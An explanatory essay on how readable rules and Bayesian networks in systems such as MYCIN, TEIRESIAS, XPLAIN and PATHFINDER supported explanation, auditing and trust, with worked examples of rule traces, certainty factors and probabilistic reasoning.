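# What inspectable structure in expert systems and graphical models delivered

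## What is inspectable structure, and what was it expected to provide?

Expert systems and graphical models are two kinds of computer program that give advice on individual cases, such as which antibiotic to give a patient. An expert system applies knowledge taken from human experts, usually written as if-then rules. A graphical model is a probability model drawn as a graph, whose missing links show which variables are independent given others. Both have inspectable structure, meaning parts that a person can read and that determine the output, such as rules, named variables, arrows and probability tables. A user manual is also readable, but it isn't inspectable structure because rewriting it doesn't change the program's answers.

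Builders promoted these systems for medicine, aviation, public administration and other high-stakes work partly because people could read them.

### Rules and the program that applies them

MYCIN, one of the best-documented expert systems, was developed at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise physicians on treating bacterial infections. Its builders later collected their papers in a book, whose opening chapter, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, defines an expert system as one that aims to provide expert-level solutions to complex problems, have a design that people can understand, and be flexible enough to take in new knowledge. Understandability was therefore a design goal from the outset.

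MYCIN stored its medical knowledge as production rules, which pair a set of conditions with a conclusion. Van Melle's chapter *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives a typical example, RULE036. Under this rule, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. Facts about the patient also have certainty factors, from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When a rule has several conditions, the program weakens the conclusion according to the least certain one.

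The stored rules and facts make up the knowledge base, which in MYCIN grew to about 500 rules. A separate program, the inference engine, applies them to a case. Because of this separation, a physician could read and criticise the medical content without reading the program code.

MYCIN's engine mostly used backward chaining, which means working from the question back to the data:

1. The engine takes a goal, such as the identity of an organism, and retrieves every rule whose conclusion bears on it. RULE036 is one.
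2. It turns any unknown condition of such a rule into a new goal. If nobody has established whether the organism grows without oxygen, the engine looks for rules that would settle that.
3. Where no rule supplies the answer, it prompts the physician. If the physician does not know, the engine ignores the rule and goes on. Otherwise it draws whatever conclusions the answers support.

Most rules gave only partial support for a hypothesis, so MYCIN's engine tried all the relevant ones instead of stopping at the first that succeeded, and accumulated the evidence for and against each hypothesis. A single conclusion could therefore rest on many rules. Tracing its origin requires a rule trace, which is a record of the rules that fired to reach the conclusion in one case, and their order. MYCIN kept this record and used it to answer users who asked how it had reached a conclusion.

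*The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, another chapter of the book, reports that the team first wrote the part of the program that selected drugs as ordinary code rather than as rules. MYCIN could explain its diagnoses but could not explain its choice of drug in the same way until a colleague redesigned that part. A programmer could have read the code, but it was not in units that a physician would recognise, and the explanation program had no rules to display.

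### A Bayesian network with three variables

A Bayesian network is a graphical model whose arrows form no cycles. It consists of the graph and a probability table for each variable (Darwiche, 2010, *Bayesian networks*). The table lists the probability of each value of the variable, given the values of its parents. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing directly to it.

Take three yes-or-no variables describing one patient: flu, allergy and cough. Flu has a probability of 0.10 and allergy a probability of 0.20. One arrow runs from flu to cough and another from allergy to cough. No arrow joins flu and allergy. The table for cough is:

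| Flu | Allergy | Probability of a cough |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 |
| Yes | No | 0.8 |
| No | Yes | 0.5 |
| No | No | 0 |

The arrows mark flu and allergy as the direct influences on coughing. People usually draw an arrow where they see a direct cause, although formally the graph describes only independence. The arrow from flu only allows coughing to depend on flu, and the table specifies how much it does.

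The missing arrow is a firmer commitment. By leaving it out, the builder claims that flu and allergy are independent, so that learning of a patient's allergy leaves the probability of flu at 0.10. A doctor who believes that people with allergies catch flu more often can point to the gap in the drawing and object. (The independence holds only as long as nobody knows whether the patient is coughing. Once a cough is known, evidence for one cause makes the other less likely.)

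A reader can challenge the table row by row. The last row implies that only flu and allergy cause coughs, and a reader can see that this is false of real patients without any training in statistics. The first row follows a common pattern called a noisy-OR gate, in which each cause acts separately. Flu alone fails to produce a cough with probability 0.2 and allergy alone with probability 0.5, so both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the probability of a cough is 0.9.

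Together the graph and tables fix the probability of all eight combinations of the three variables:

P(flu, allergy, cough) = P(flu) × P(allergy) × P(cough | flu, allergy)

Darwiche notes that exactly one probability distribution satisfies a complete Bayesian network. Its tables therefore cannot contradict each other, as two rules in an expert system can, though every number in them may still be wrong.

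With three variables, the network needs six numbers where an unrestricted distribution would need seven. The difference becomes enormous as variables are added. *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems* (Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues, 1993) describes CHILD, a network for diagnosing heart disease in newborn babies, developed with the Great Ormond Street children's hospital in London. Its 20 variables have more than a billion possible configurations, yet the network required only 230 separate numerical judgements. For example, one table entry gives a 90 percent chance that a baby with a particular heart malformation will show enlargement of the left ventricle. A cardiologist can agree or disagree with that figure without knowing anything else about the network.

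Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, pointed out that the graph also encodes independence claims, which stay the same however carelessly someone fills in the probability tables. A reader can therefore check the graph before debating the probabilities.

### Models without readable parts

An opaque learned model is fitted to data, and its parameters have no meanings that a reader can check one by one. The usual example is a deep neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numerical weights in those layers until the outputs fit the examples. Such a network could also estimate the probability of flu from a patient's symptoms, and might do it better than the three-variable model above. But no single weight would correspond to a statement that a doctor could dispute, such as "half of people with an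 allergy and no flu have a cough".

A model can be learned from data and still have inspectable structure. Statisticians often estimate the tables of a Bayesian network from patient records, and sometimes the arrows as well, but the network still has named variables and table entries that people can read.

Machine-learning models can be explained too, but a rule that fired in MYCIN was part of the computation itself. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) contrasts early expert systems with most machine-learning models, for which explaining often means building a simpler surrogate that approximates the original. A surrogate may be readable, but it can be wrong about the original model because it does not determine that model's output.

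The contrast is somewhat weaker for large models. PATHFINDER, a Bayesian network for diagnosing lymph node diseases, required more than 75,000 subjective probabilities, according to Spiegelhalter and colleagues. Each number has a meaning, but probably no one outside the project would read them all.

### From rules to deep learning

The rule-based approach grew out of DENDRAL, a program that Stanford researchers started in the mid-1960s to work out the structure of organic molecules. Work on MYCIN was under way by 1973, when the team described its goals in a first grant application, and the term "expert system" became common around 1975. During the 1980s many companies adopted expert systems, often using commercial packages that supplied the inference engine and left the customer to write the rules.

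Physicians and statisticians were using probability earlier than this sequence suggests. In 1961, they were already diagnosing congenital heart disease with a very simple probabilistic model, which assumed that symptoms are independent of each other once the disease is known. But artificial intelligence researchers mostly avoided probability because they doubted it could represent expert knowledge and thought the calculations would be impossibly large for realistic problems.

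They changed their minds because of the discovery that independence assumptions, read off a graph, could break a large calculation into small local ones. Pearl and others published the main methods during the 1980s, and probabilistic networks spread from the late 1980s onward. By 1993 Spiegelhalter and colleagues could name commercial software for building them.

Deep learning became the leading approach from about 2012, when a deep neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The periods overlap a good deal, and rules and Bayesian networks remained in use. But from then on, most research effort went into models whose parameters nobody could interpret individually.

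### Parts, derivations and reasons

"You can read it" can mean different things. A person might inspect the parts of a model, such as RULE036 or the 0.5 in the cough table. They might inspect the derivation of one answer, such as the rule trace for this patient or the arithmetic from a cough to a revised probability of flu. Or they might want the reasons for believing the parts, such as the study or clinical experience behind the 0.5.

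A system can offer one of these without the others. Recording every multiplication in a neural network gives a complete derivation but explains very little, because the individual numbers have no meaning on their own. MYCIN's parts and derivations were both readable, but the reasons for its rules were mostly missing. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule omits the reason, which is that the drug is deposited in developing bone and permanently blackens the teeth.

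Without stated reasons, rules also look more alike than they are. The book's closing chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, lists several kinds of knowledge that MYCIN's format did not distinguish. A definition, such as "all *E. coli* are gram-negative rods", had the same form as a rule of thumb or a chance correlation observed at one hospital. Readers need to know which kind of knowledge a rule contains to judge how far to rely on it.

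The MYCIN team added fields to its rules that recorded the author, literature references and a written justification. These helped human readers, but the program only printed them, so deleting a justification would not have changed any diagnosis. In that sense, the reasons for a rule lie outside the inspectable structure even when they are written down.

### Three promises

Builders hoped that outsiders would be able to audit readable systems, that errors would be caught, and that users and regulators would trust the systems. Each of these hopes could be met or disappointed independently of the others.

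Auditability is the ability of someone other than the builder to find out why a system gave an output and whether it should have. The MYCIN papers offer some early support for it. The team's medical experts could examine and criticise the rules without difficulty, and *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* contrasts this with an earlier attempt to store the same knowledge as a web of linked concepts. But those experts were collaborators who had supplied the rules. Better evidence would be an outsider, such as a court-appointed expert or a hospital reviewer, starting from a disputed output and establishing both how the system reached it and whether it was right. If outsiders regularly needed the builders' help, or could follow every step and still not judge the result, that would count against the claim that inspectable structure provides auditability.

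The claim about errors is hard to test because people tend to read a system and run it together. MYCIN's experts found the sources of bad performance fairly easily, but largely by watching the program work through cases. *Major Lessons from This Work* concludes that the best test of a knowledge base is empirical, and that static checks, which search automatically for logical faults without running any cases, were not sufficient. CHILD's history is also mixed. Its builders removed one arrow because it made no physiological sense and the expert's own probabilities showed no dependence there, a kind of fault that reading can reveal. They also altered 13 of the 114 probability distributions after typical cases produced unreasonable answers.

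Finding a fault is different from locating its cause. A wrong answer in a test case can reveal a fault in any system, even an opaque one, and readable parts may then make the repair easier. To show that inspectable structure also helps people catch errors, we would need examples of faults that readers or static checks found before use and that ordinary testing had missed. Serious errors that stayed visible for years while people relied on the system would count against that claim.

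As for trust, the MYCIN team assumed that physicians would not take advice from an "unexaminable source of expertise". They also argued on legal grounds that established guidelines discouraged physicians from prescribing drugs without understanding why they were appropriate. The team therefore made a program's ability to explain its advice one of seven conditions for physicians to accept it. Spiegelhalter and colleagues similarly hoped that CHILD would be a "reasonably transparent diagnostic aid", although it was only a demonstration at that stage.

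These were expectations about other people's behaviour, and the MYCIN team acknowledged that it had based its early list largely on its own intuitions and observations. The expectation extends easily to regulators, who also have to answer for systems they did not build. The clearest support would be a regulator or hospital that accepted a readable system, refused an equally accurate opaque one, and gave readability as the reason. Approvals based on test results alone would count against it, and so would accurate, readable systems that nobody used. Any trust that did follow would be worth having only if people who could read the system were also better at rejecting its wrong answers. A regulator might well approve a set of rules because someone could check them, even if nobody had.

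## What could a user learn by asking an expert system why?

MYCIN's explanation facility began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, the program's main author, had added a command, RULE, that displayed the current rule in LISP, the language MYCIN was written in. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, another chapter of the MYCIN book, reports that the team realized at its weekly meetings that an English translation of the rule would give physicians a partial justification for the program's questions. Randall Davis, whose thesis grew out of this work, later replaced RULE with WHY and added a second command, HOW.

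### Following the steroids rule

RULE543, known as the steroids rule, deals with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, gives four conditions for it:

1. The infection that needs treatment is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available, meaning that no laboratory result points directly to the organism.
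3. The infection is bacterial.
4. The patient is receiving corticosteroids, which are drugs that weaken the immune response.

If all four hold, there is evidence that the cause is *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

In a sample consultation about a patient called J. Smith, MYCIN's twenty-third question is whether Smith is a compromised host, meaning someone with poor defences against infection. The physician types WHY three times instead of answering.

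| Command | Rule that MYCIN prints | What the physician learns |
|---|---|---|
| First WHY | RULE343: if Smith is not a compromised host, Smith is definitely not immunosuppressed | The question is a way of settling whether Smith's immune system is suppressed |
| Second WHY | RULE395: if Smith is not immunosuppressed, Smith has definitely not received corticosteroids | The program needs the immune status in order to settle whether Smith takes steroids |
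| Third WHY | RULE543, with its first three conditions listed as already established | Steroid use is the only open condition, and it would point to three particular bacteria |

Each WHY moves one step up the chain of goals, from the question on the screen towards the diagnosis. HOW goes the other way, from a fact to its origin. Both commands rely on a record that MYCIN builds as it runs, which Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, call the history tree. Each node represents a goal and lists the question or rules that MYCIN used to pursue it, along with the condition that stopped each failed rule. In one of their examples, a physician uses HOW to query a staining result, and MYCIN replies "You said so", with the number of the earlier question. When the physician uses HOW to query the organism's need for oxygen, MYCIN shows a rule and its certainty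 factors.

In the Smith case, the physician finally answers no. MYCIN then concludes that Smith has not received steroids, without asking about them directly, and RULE543 fails. After the consultation, the physician can ask whether the program considered steroids. The reply identifies the condition that failed, and follow-up questions lead back to RULE395 and question 23.

The chain works only if whoever answers question 23 counts every patient on steroids as a compromised host. If a physician understood the phrase more narrowly, MYCIN would rule out steroids with complete certainty, even if the patient's drug chart listed them. An auditor could find this dependence by asking WHY three times before the physician answers, but could not find it from the final recommendation.

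The trace was also faithful, since it consisted of the rules the engine had actually tried. But MYCIN could interpret WHY in only one way, roughly as "which rule needs this fact, and what does that rule conclude?" A physician might have wanted to know why steroids should suggest *E. coli*, or why this question came before another. Davis recognised at the time that the program lacked the knowledge to answer either question.

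### What was missing from the rules

These gaps became obvious when Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. The team expected the rules to be suitable teaching material because they came from experts and were in plain English. Clancey was surprised by how little the explanation facility could help a student.

Students needed the medical reason for the steroids rule. Steroids impair the immune response, which leaves the patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live in the body, such as *E. coli*. MYCIN did not contain this explanation. The omission matters to practising doctors too, because someone who knows the reason for a rule can tell when to break it. For example, when an infection might kill a young child, a doctor may reasonably prescribe tetracycline even though it discolours teeth, but MYCIN's rule against the drug does not include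 this exception.

The certainty factors were also hard to interpret. Clancey found that in rules about causes, they generally combined probability with a judgement about how important it was to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment. So the 0.4 for *E. coli* might partly reflect the danger of leaving it untreated. A hospital reviewer could not check that number simply by comparing it with patient records, because a mismatch might be deliberate.

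Conditions that looked alike could also serve different purposes. RULE535 links alcoholism to certain kinds of bacterial meningitis, and one of its conditions is that the patient is over 17. This condition stops the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, and is not evidence about the bacteria. Nothing in the rule distinguishes it from the conditions that are medical evidence.

RULE535 and RULE543 have the same first three conditions. The order of these conditions makes the program establish that there is meningitis, then that it is bacterial, and only then look for particular bacteria. Working from the general to the specific is a sensible diagnostic strategy and a useful one to teach. But this strategy was not written in any rule, so WHY could not display it. Clancey had to work it out by drawing diagrams of how the rules called one another.

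Other parts of the order were arbitrary. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and a rule's number depended on when someone had entered it. It could consider alcoholism before steroids only because rule 535 comes before rule 543. One sample consultation moves from neurosurgery to crowded housing, alcoholism and hospital-acquired infection. A student who looked for an expert's reasoning in that sequence would mostly learn how the rules were numbered.

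Clancey's most important finding for auditability is probably that people who hadn't written the rules had difficulty modifying them. RULE500, for example, converts the protein level in spinal fluid into evidence for or against four types of meningitis, using five ranges and a separate set of certainty factors for each. The expert's much simpler idea was that low protein suggests a virus and high protein suggests bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis. Someone new to the system would see a table of numbers and be unable to tell which ones they could safely change.

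Clancey later reorganised MYCIN's knowledge into a new system, NEOMYCIN, and needed many hours with the people who wrote the original rules to untangle them. This is one developer's account, not an experiment, and it gives no figures for how often people failed. But Clancey had worked on MYCIN for years and could consult the people who wrote it, advantages that an outside auditor would usually lack.

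### Suggestive names

A more basic objection to reading rules in English predates Clancey's work. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticised fellow AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names that suggested more than the programs contained. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's lists these "wishful mnemonics" among the three mistakes at the centre of the paper. McDermott's example was a program that represents happiness by linking a symbol called HAPPINESS to one called STATE-OF-MIND. His remedy, quoted in the essay *Truly Part of You*, was for the programmer to replace such names with meaningless ones such as G1073 and "see if he still admires his system".

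With arbitrary symbols in place of its terms, RULE543 would read roughly: "If G1 is G2, only G3 is available, G4 is G5 and G6 is true, then there is evidence for G7 (0.4), G8 (0.2) or G9 (0.1)." If the same substitutions were made throughout the knowledge base, MYCIN would reach the same conclusions with the same certainty factors. The engine only matches symbols and has little other information to use. Clancey points out, for example, that the knowledge base never states that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

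McDermott's objection holds against the claim that MYCIN understood meningitis, but it is weaker against the claim that people could inspect the program. A physician knows what corticosteroids are, and supplies that meaning when answering the question and when reading the rule. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, made a similar point in an essay that SWI-Prolog reproduces. He thought MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense, provided that the user had some and understood the program's limitations.

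This arrangement depends on a name meaning the same thing to the reader as it does in the rules, and in MYCIN the two meanings sometimes came to differ. Clancey describes how the term "significance" gradually came to cover both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination. MYCIN's answers could remain correct because the program needed only a link between the data and the conclusion. But a reader who assumed the word had its usual meaning could misread the rules that contained it. With an arbitrary name such as G1073, the reader would at least have known to check how the rules used the term.

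### Tracing a mistake to a missing rule

If the trace was a poor teacher, it was much better at helping someone who already knew the right answer. Davis built a program called TEIRESIAS so that a medical expert could correct MYCIN without being able to program. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, works through a case in which MYCIN has named *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas* as the likely causes of a blood infection. The expert replies that *Pseudomonas* should not be there and that two other organisms are missing. The repair then goes as follows:

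1. TEIRESIAS displays RULE184, which produced the *Pseudomonas* conclusion. One of its conditions is that the organism's broader category is unknown.
2. The expert accepts the rule but says that this condition should have failed, because the category should have been Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of gut bacteria.
3. TEIRESIAS displays the two rules that might have established that category, and marks the condition that stopped each one. The expert accepts both rules and agrees that neither should have applied to this patient. A rule must therefore be missing.
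4. The expert types a new rule in English. TEIRESIAS misreads it at first, and the expert corrects the translation.
5. TEIRESIAS compares the new rule with existing ones on the same topic and points out that they usually mention where the organism entered the body. The expert agrees to add this condition.
6. TEIRESIAS runs the case again. With the category now known, *Pseudomonas* disappears and the two missing organisms appear.

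Adding one rule, RULE383, corrected all three errors. Running the case, as in an ordinary test, showed that the answer was wrong. Because the system's parts were readable, the trace also narrowed the search for the cause to a few rules, and then to a specific gap between them.

It was also an easy case, because Davis had created the fault by deleting an existing rule and played the expert himself. He acknowledged that adding one rule at a time suits the later stages of development, when a system is nearly complete. He also only briefly considered how a new rule might affect the rest of the knowledge base. Rerunning the case showed that the repair worked for this patient, but the new rule could still worsen the advice for others.

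TEIRESIAS also required the expert to type a reason for the new rule. The team wanted this because its experts had sometimes looked "in astonishment" at old rules that seemed to make little sense. For RULE383, Davis wrote that the system had failed to conclude the category, which let RULE184 reach a wrong conclusion. This explains why someone added the rule but not why it is medically sound, which a later reviewer would most need to know.

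### Building the reasons into the program

NEOMYCIN supplied part of what was missing by separating medical facts from diagnostic strategy. For instance, it had a general rule to pursue the unusual causes of a disease if there were any, and a separate list of the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. A person could now read the strategy, but the medical reasons for individual rules were still absent.

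William Swartout went further with XPLAIN, which he described in 1983. His test case was a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that becomes toxic not far above the useful dose. The existing program could translate its own code into English, so a user could learn that it reduced the dose when the patient's blood calcium was high. It could not explain why, because the programmers had used the reason when writing the code but had not included it in the program.

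Swartout's solution was to have a computer write the advice program from two kinds of recorded knowledge. The first was a model of medical facts, such as the fact that high calcium and digitalis each make the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm disturbance. The second was a set of general principles for giving advice. One was that if a finding adds to a danger that the drug also poses, the program should check for that finding and lower the dose when it is present. An automatic program writer searched the medical model for every finding that fitted the principle and wrote code to handle each one. It also recorded every step, so when a user asked why the program had asked for the calcium level, XPLAIN could trace the record back and print the medical argument.

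XPLAIN's program writer generated the code from the system's reasons, unlike MYCIN's written justifications, which played no part in producing its code. XPLAIN's reasons were therefore part of the inspectable structure, and if someone corrected a medical fact and ran the program writer again, the advice could change. The reasons could still be wrong, and a false medical fact would yield bad advice supported by a coherent argument.

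Swartout and colleagues extended the approach in the Explainable Expert Systems project, which continued into the early 1990s. It recorded definitions of terms separately from facts and problem-solving methods. A later version could answer follow-up questions by explaining a point differently.

This took much more work than writing rules. Someone writing rules for MYCIN could add the steroids rule in a few lines and test it the same day. To get the equivalent from XPLAIN, the builder had to set out the physiology and a general principle that covered it, and needed a program writer that could combine the two. Swartout rebuilt major portions of the digitalis program this way, but not all of it. Clancey saw a similar burden in his own proposals, which risked turning the expert into a "taxonomist of his or her own knowledge".

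Clancey found that physicians very often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, or gave only slow and tentative explanations, so sometimes there is no justification to record. Where there is one, someone has to decide how much of it to include. An explanation for avoiding tetracycline can stop at discoloured teeth or go on to the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone.

### What physicians said they wanted

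The effort would be easier to justify if physicians insisted on explanations. MYCIN's builders assumed they would, but *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of their book, concedes that the team could not prove explanations made a difference without testing a system in a clinic.

*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports a 1980 survey of 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford tutorial on computers in medicine. The other 61 were Stanford faculty members or affiliated local doctors who answered a questionnaire sent to 149 people.

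Physicians surveyed by Teach and Shortliffe rated 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do, on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions came first, averaging 1.42, followed by portability and flexibility at 1.14. The statement that a system should never make an incorrect diagnosis averaged −0.45. These demands varied little between groups of physicians, and explanation still came first when tutorial participants answered again at the end of the course. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate it was.

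The ranking is decent evidence that these physicians liked the idea of explanations, but it does not show that they preferred explanation to accuracy. The accuracy statements were about perfect accuracy, and a doctor who knows that human consultants make mistakes could easily reject them while still caring a great deal about error rates. The physicians also rated each statement separately, so they never had to choose between a system that explained itself and one that was right more often.

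The sample also favoured the builders' view. More than half of the respondents had signed up for a course taught by researchers developing such systems, and nearly six in ten of the others who received the questionnaire did not return it. Teach and Shortliffe warned that they could not generalise to all American physicians with certainty, but said they had no reason to expect markedly different results from a national survey.

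Even a perfect sample would have shown only what physicians said they wanted. To find out whether explanations led physicians to use a system, researchers would have had to offer working systems with and without explanations and compare how many physicians kept using each. MYCIN could explain its reasoning better than most programs of its time but never entered routine use.

The survey also did not specify what counted as an explanation. Some respondents might have been satisfied with a printout of RULE543, while others may have had in mind an explanation based on physiology, which MYCIN lacked. Teach and Shortliffe recommended that a system justify its advice in "understandable and persuasive" terms. But a doctor would want to be persuaded only when the advice was right, and the questionnaire could not measure whether explanations helped anyone tell right advice from wrong.

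## Are Bayesian networks easier to audit than rules?

A Bayesian network's assumptions are easier to audit than those in MYCIN's rules, because each assumption of independence appears in the graph as a missing arrow. But a single answer is often harder to follow, because a network has no chain of fired rules for a user to read.

### The assumptions behind certainty factors

MYCIN's builders adopted certainty factors partly to avoid the independence assumption of early probabilistic programs. A physician could give each rule a number without considering the other rules. When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors *a* and *b*, MYCIN combined them as *a* + *b* − *ab*. Factors of 0.5 and 0.9 gave 0.95, whether or not the evidence for the two rules was independent.

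Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, asked what the factors could mean as probabilities. The problem with the builders' original definition was that the order of the evidence affected the result. In Heckerman's example, a hypothesis starts with a probability of 40 percent, and a doctor learns of two findings, one with a factor of 0.7 and the other −0.5. The probability ends at 41 percent if the favourable finding comes first, and at 76 percent if it comes second.

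Defining the certainty factor in terms of the likelihood ratio works better. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For supporting evidence, the certainty factor is then 1 minus the reciprocal of the ratio, so the 0.6 in RULE036 would mean that the evidence multiplies the odds of *Bacteroides* by 2.5. Heckerman's article *The Certainty-Factor Model* explains that, with this definition, MYCIN's formula for combining rules follows exactly from probability theory, but only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false.

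The assumption that clues are independent when the hypothesis is false is especially hard to satisfy. Suppose someone is identifying an aircraft from its speed and size. These clues may be independent for any one type of aircraft. But "not a jumbo jet" covers everything from fighters to light aircraft, and within that mixture a high speed suggests a fighter and therefore a small fuselage.

Certainty factors needed stronger assumptions than the simple probability models they replaced. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) concluded that such methods had "merely obscured" the assumptions. RULE036 can therefore look sensible to an auditor on its own, even though its certainty factor is valid only if certain other evidence is independent of it. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 1988) argued that the meaning of an uncertain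 rule usually depends on other rules, even though people can edit its text separately. Edward Shortliffe, who had co-invented certainty factors, later helped to set out their limits in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, written with Heckerman. It recommended Bayesian networks, also known as belief networks, as a promising alternative.

Experience with PATHFINDER, the lymph node program, supported the same conclusion. Its first version worked through logical rules in a fixed order, so it annoyed its expert pathologist with irrelevant questions. A later version used Dempster–Shafer theory, another alternative to ordinary probability. The team then switched to a simple probability model without telling the pathologist, who soon exclaimed that the program's diagnoses had improved. According to Heckerman and colleagues, a formal study later confirmed the improvement and found that the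 simple model also agreed with the pathologist more closely than certainty factors did.

### One cough with two possible causes

In a group of 1,000 patients who match the small network of flu, allergy and cough, 100 have flu, and 82 of them are coughing. Of the 900 without flu, 180 have an allergy, and half of those, 90, are coughing. That makes 172 coughing patients, 82 of whom have flu, so a cough raises the probability of flu from 10 percent to about 48 percent.

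Suppose the doctor then learns that the patient has an allergy. Of the 1,000 patients, 108 have both a cough and an allergy, and 18 of those have flu, so the probability of flu falls to about 17 percent. The allergy accounts for the cough, which leaves less reason to suspect flu. Statisticians call this "explaining away."

Nobody had to enter the 48 or the 17 percent. Both follow from the six numbers in the network.

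Separate rules handle this pattern poorly. On Heckerman's reading of certainty factors, the first step would become "if the patient has a cough, there is evidence for flu (0.88)". Because allergies cause coughs, the builder might also write "if the patient has an allergy, there is evidence for a cough". Chaining the two rules makes an allergy count as evidence for flu, when an allergy that explains the cough should make flu less likely.

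The obvious repair is to add a rule that counts an allergy as evidence against flu. In a coughing patient, the correct factor for this rule is −0.78. In a patient who isn't coughing, the allergy should make no difference, so the correct factor is 0. A single rule can't have both factors, so the builder has to write separate rules for different combinations of findings. That is manageable for two findings, but ten yes-or-no findings have 1,024 combinations.

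In a clinical example from Heckerman and colleagues, a rule treats peritonitis, an inflammation of the abdominal lining, as evidence for appendicitis. Signs of a ruptured ectopic pregnancy make peritonitis more likely but appendicitis less likely, because the pregnancy can explain the peritonitis. A program that passed the increase through the rule would wrongly rate appendicitis as more likely.

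A rule's number can also depend on facts that aren't in the rule. Suppose allergies become twice as common in pollen season, affecting 40 percent of patients. The correct factor for the rule from cough to flu drops from 0.88 to 0.76, although flu hasn't changed. In the network, the builder changes only the allergy figure, from 0.20 to 0.40. Heckerman points out that physicians also tend to find the network's numbers easier to estimate, because they would rather judge how often a disease causes a symptom than how strongly a symptom indicates a disease.

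### Following an answer in a large network

A reader can check the flu calculation by hand. QMR-DT, a network for internal medicine, is much harder to follow. *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base* (Shwe, Middleton and colleagues, 1991) describes a graph that connects 534 diseases to 4,040 findings with 40,740 arrows. On average, each finding has about ten possible causes and each disease has arrows to about 76 findings.

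Entering a finding can lower the probability of a disease even when no arrow runs from that disease to the finding. The new finding may support a rival disease, which then explains away another finding that the two diseases share. The team's test cases had an average of 18 findings present, and with that many, many such effects can occur at once. Each is the same kind of calculation as the one for flu, but a complete list would be too long for a doctor to use.

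PATHFINDER's designers dealt with this by having the program answer a smaller question. When it recommended looking for monocytoid cells, a type of white blood cell, it drew a bar for each possible result. Each bar showed how that result would shift the balance between the two leading diagnoses, early AIDS and a benign overgrowth of lymph tissue. A pathologist could quickly see why the observation was worth making. But the chart didn't explain why those two diagnoses were leading, so a pathologist who doubted that ranking would have to look elsewhere.

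### The same test counted twice

The advantage of a graph is clearer when the fault lies in an assumption. Suppose a disease affects 1 patient in 100, so the odds before testing are 1 to 99. The network has an arrow from the disease to each of two tests but no arrow between the tests, and each test has a likelihood ratio of 10. If both tests are positive, the model multiplies the odds by 10 twice, which gives 100 to 99, or a probability of about 50 percent.

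If the two tests always agree, perhaps because a laboratory reports one measurement under two names, the second result adds no information. The correct odds are then 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 percent, but the model gives about 50 percent.

Certainty factors produce the same error. Each test would have a factor of 0.9, and MYCIN's formula would combine the two factors into 0.99, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by 100. Heckerman gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that the Chernobyl nuclear accident had killed thousands of people. Rules with certainty factors would count them as three pieces of evidence even if they all came from the same source.

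Anyone can see that the network has no arrow between the two tests, but a reader has to know the tests to recognise that this is wrong. A laboratory technician might object at once, while a statistician might reasonably accept the omission because many pairs of tests are independent once the disease is known.

The statistician could still catch the error, because the graph gives a specific prediction to check against patient records. If each test detects 90 percent of cases and wrongly flags 9 percent of healthy people, the model predicts that the results will disagree in about 16 percent of patients. A few hundred records with no disagreements would be strong evidence of a missing arrow.

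### Where the numbers came from, and how they failed

PATHFINDER covered more than 60 diseases, and its second version also represented dependencies between microscopic features. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) reports that software derived most of the network's roughly 75,000 probabilities from other probabilities, but that the project's pathologist, Bharat Nathwani, still had to supply 13,736. This took about 39 hours, or roughly ten seconds per number. Anyone auditing these judgements would have little to examine besides the numbers.

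To evaluate the program, another pathologist entered what she saw in 53 cases, and Nathwani rated the resulting diagnoses without knowing which version had produced them. The first version, which treated all features as independent once the disease was known, averaged 8.0 out of 10, and the second averaged 8.9. In a separate comparison based on the consequences for patients, the second version's best diagnosis matched Nathwani's in 50 cases and the first version's in 47.

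The dependencies helped partly by making the questions easier to answer, because Nathwani could judge a cell's colour more reliably after specifying the type of cell. But he had also supplied the probabilities, rated the output and set the standard for a correct diagnosis, so the results are good evidence that the network reproduced his judgement but weaker evidence that the diagnoses were right.

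Heckerman and Nathwani considered using each patient's true disease as the standard, but decided against it because pathologists who don't specialise in lymph nodes often misidentify features under the microscope. In an earlier study, those mistakes had been large enough to hide the difference between the two versions. An auditor who looked only at the network would miss this source of error.

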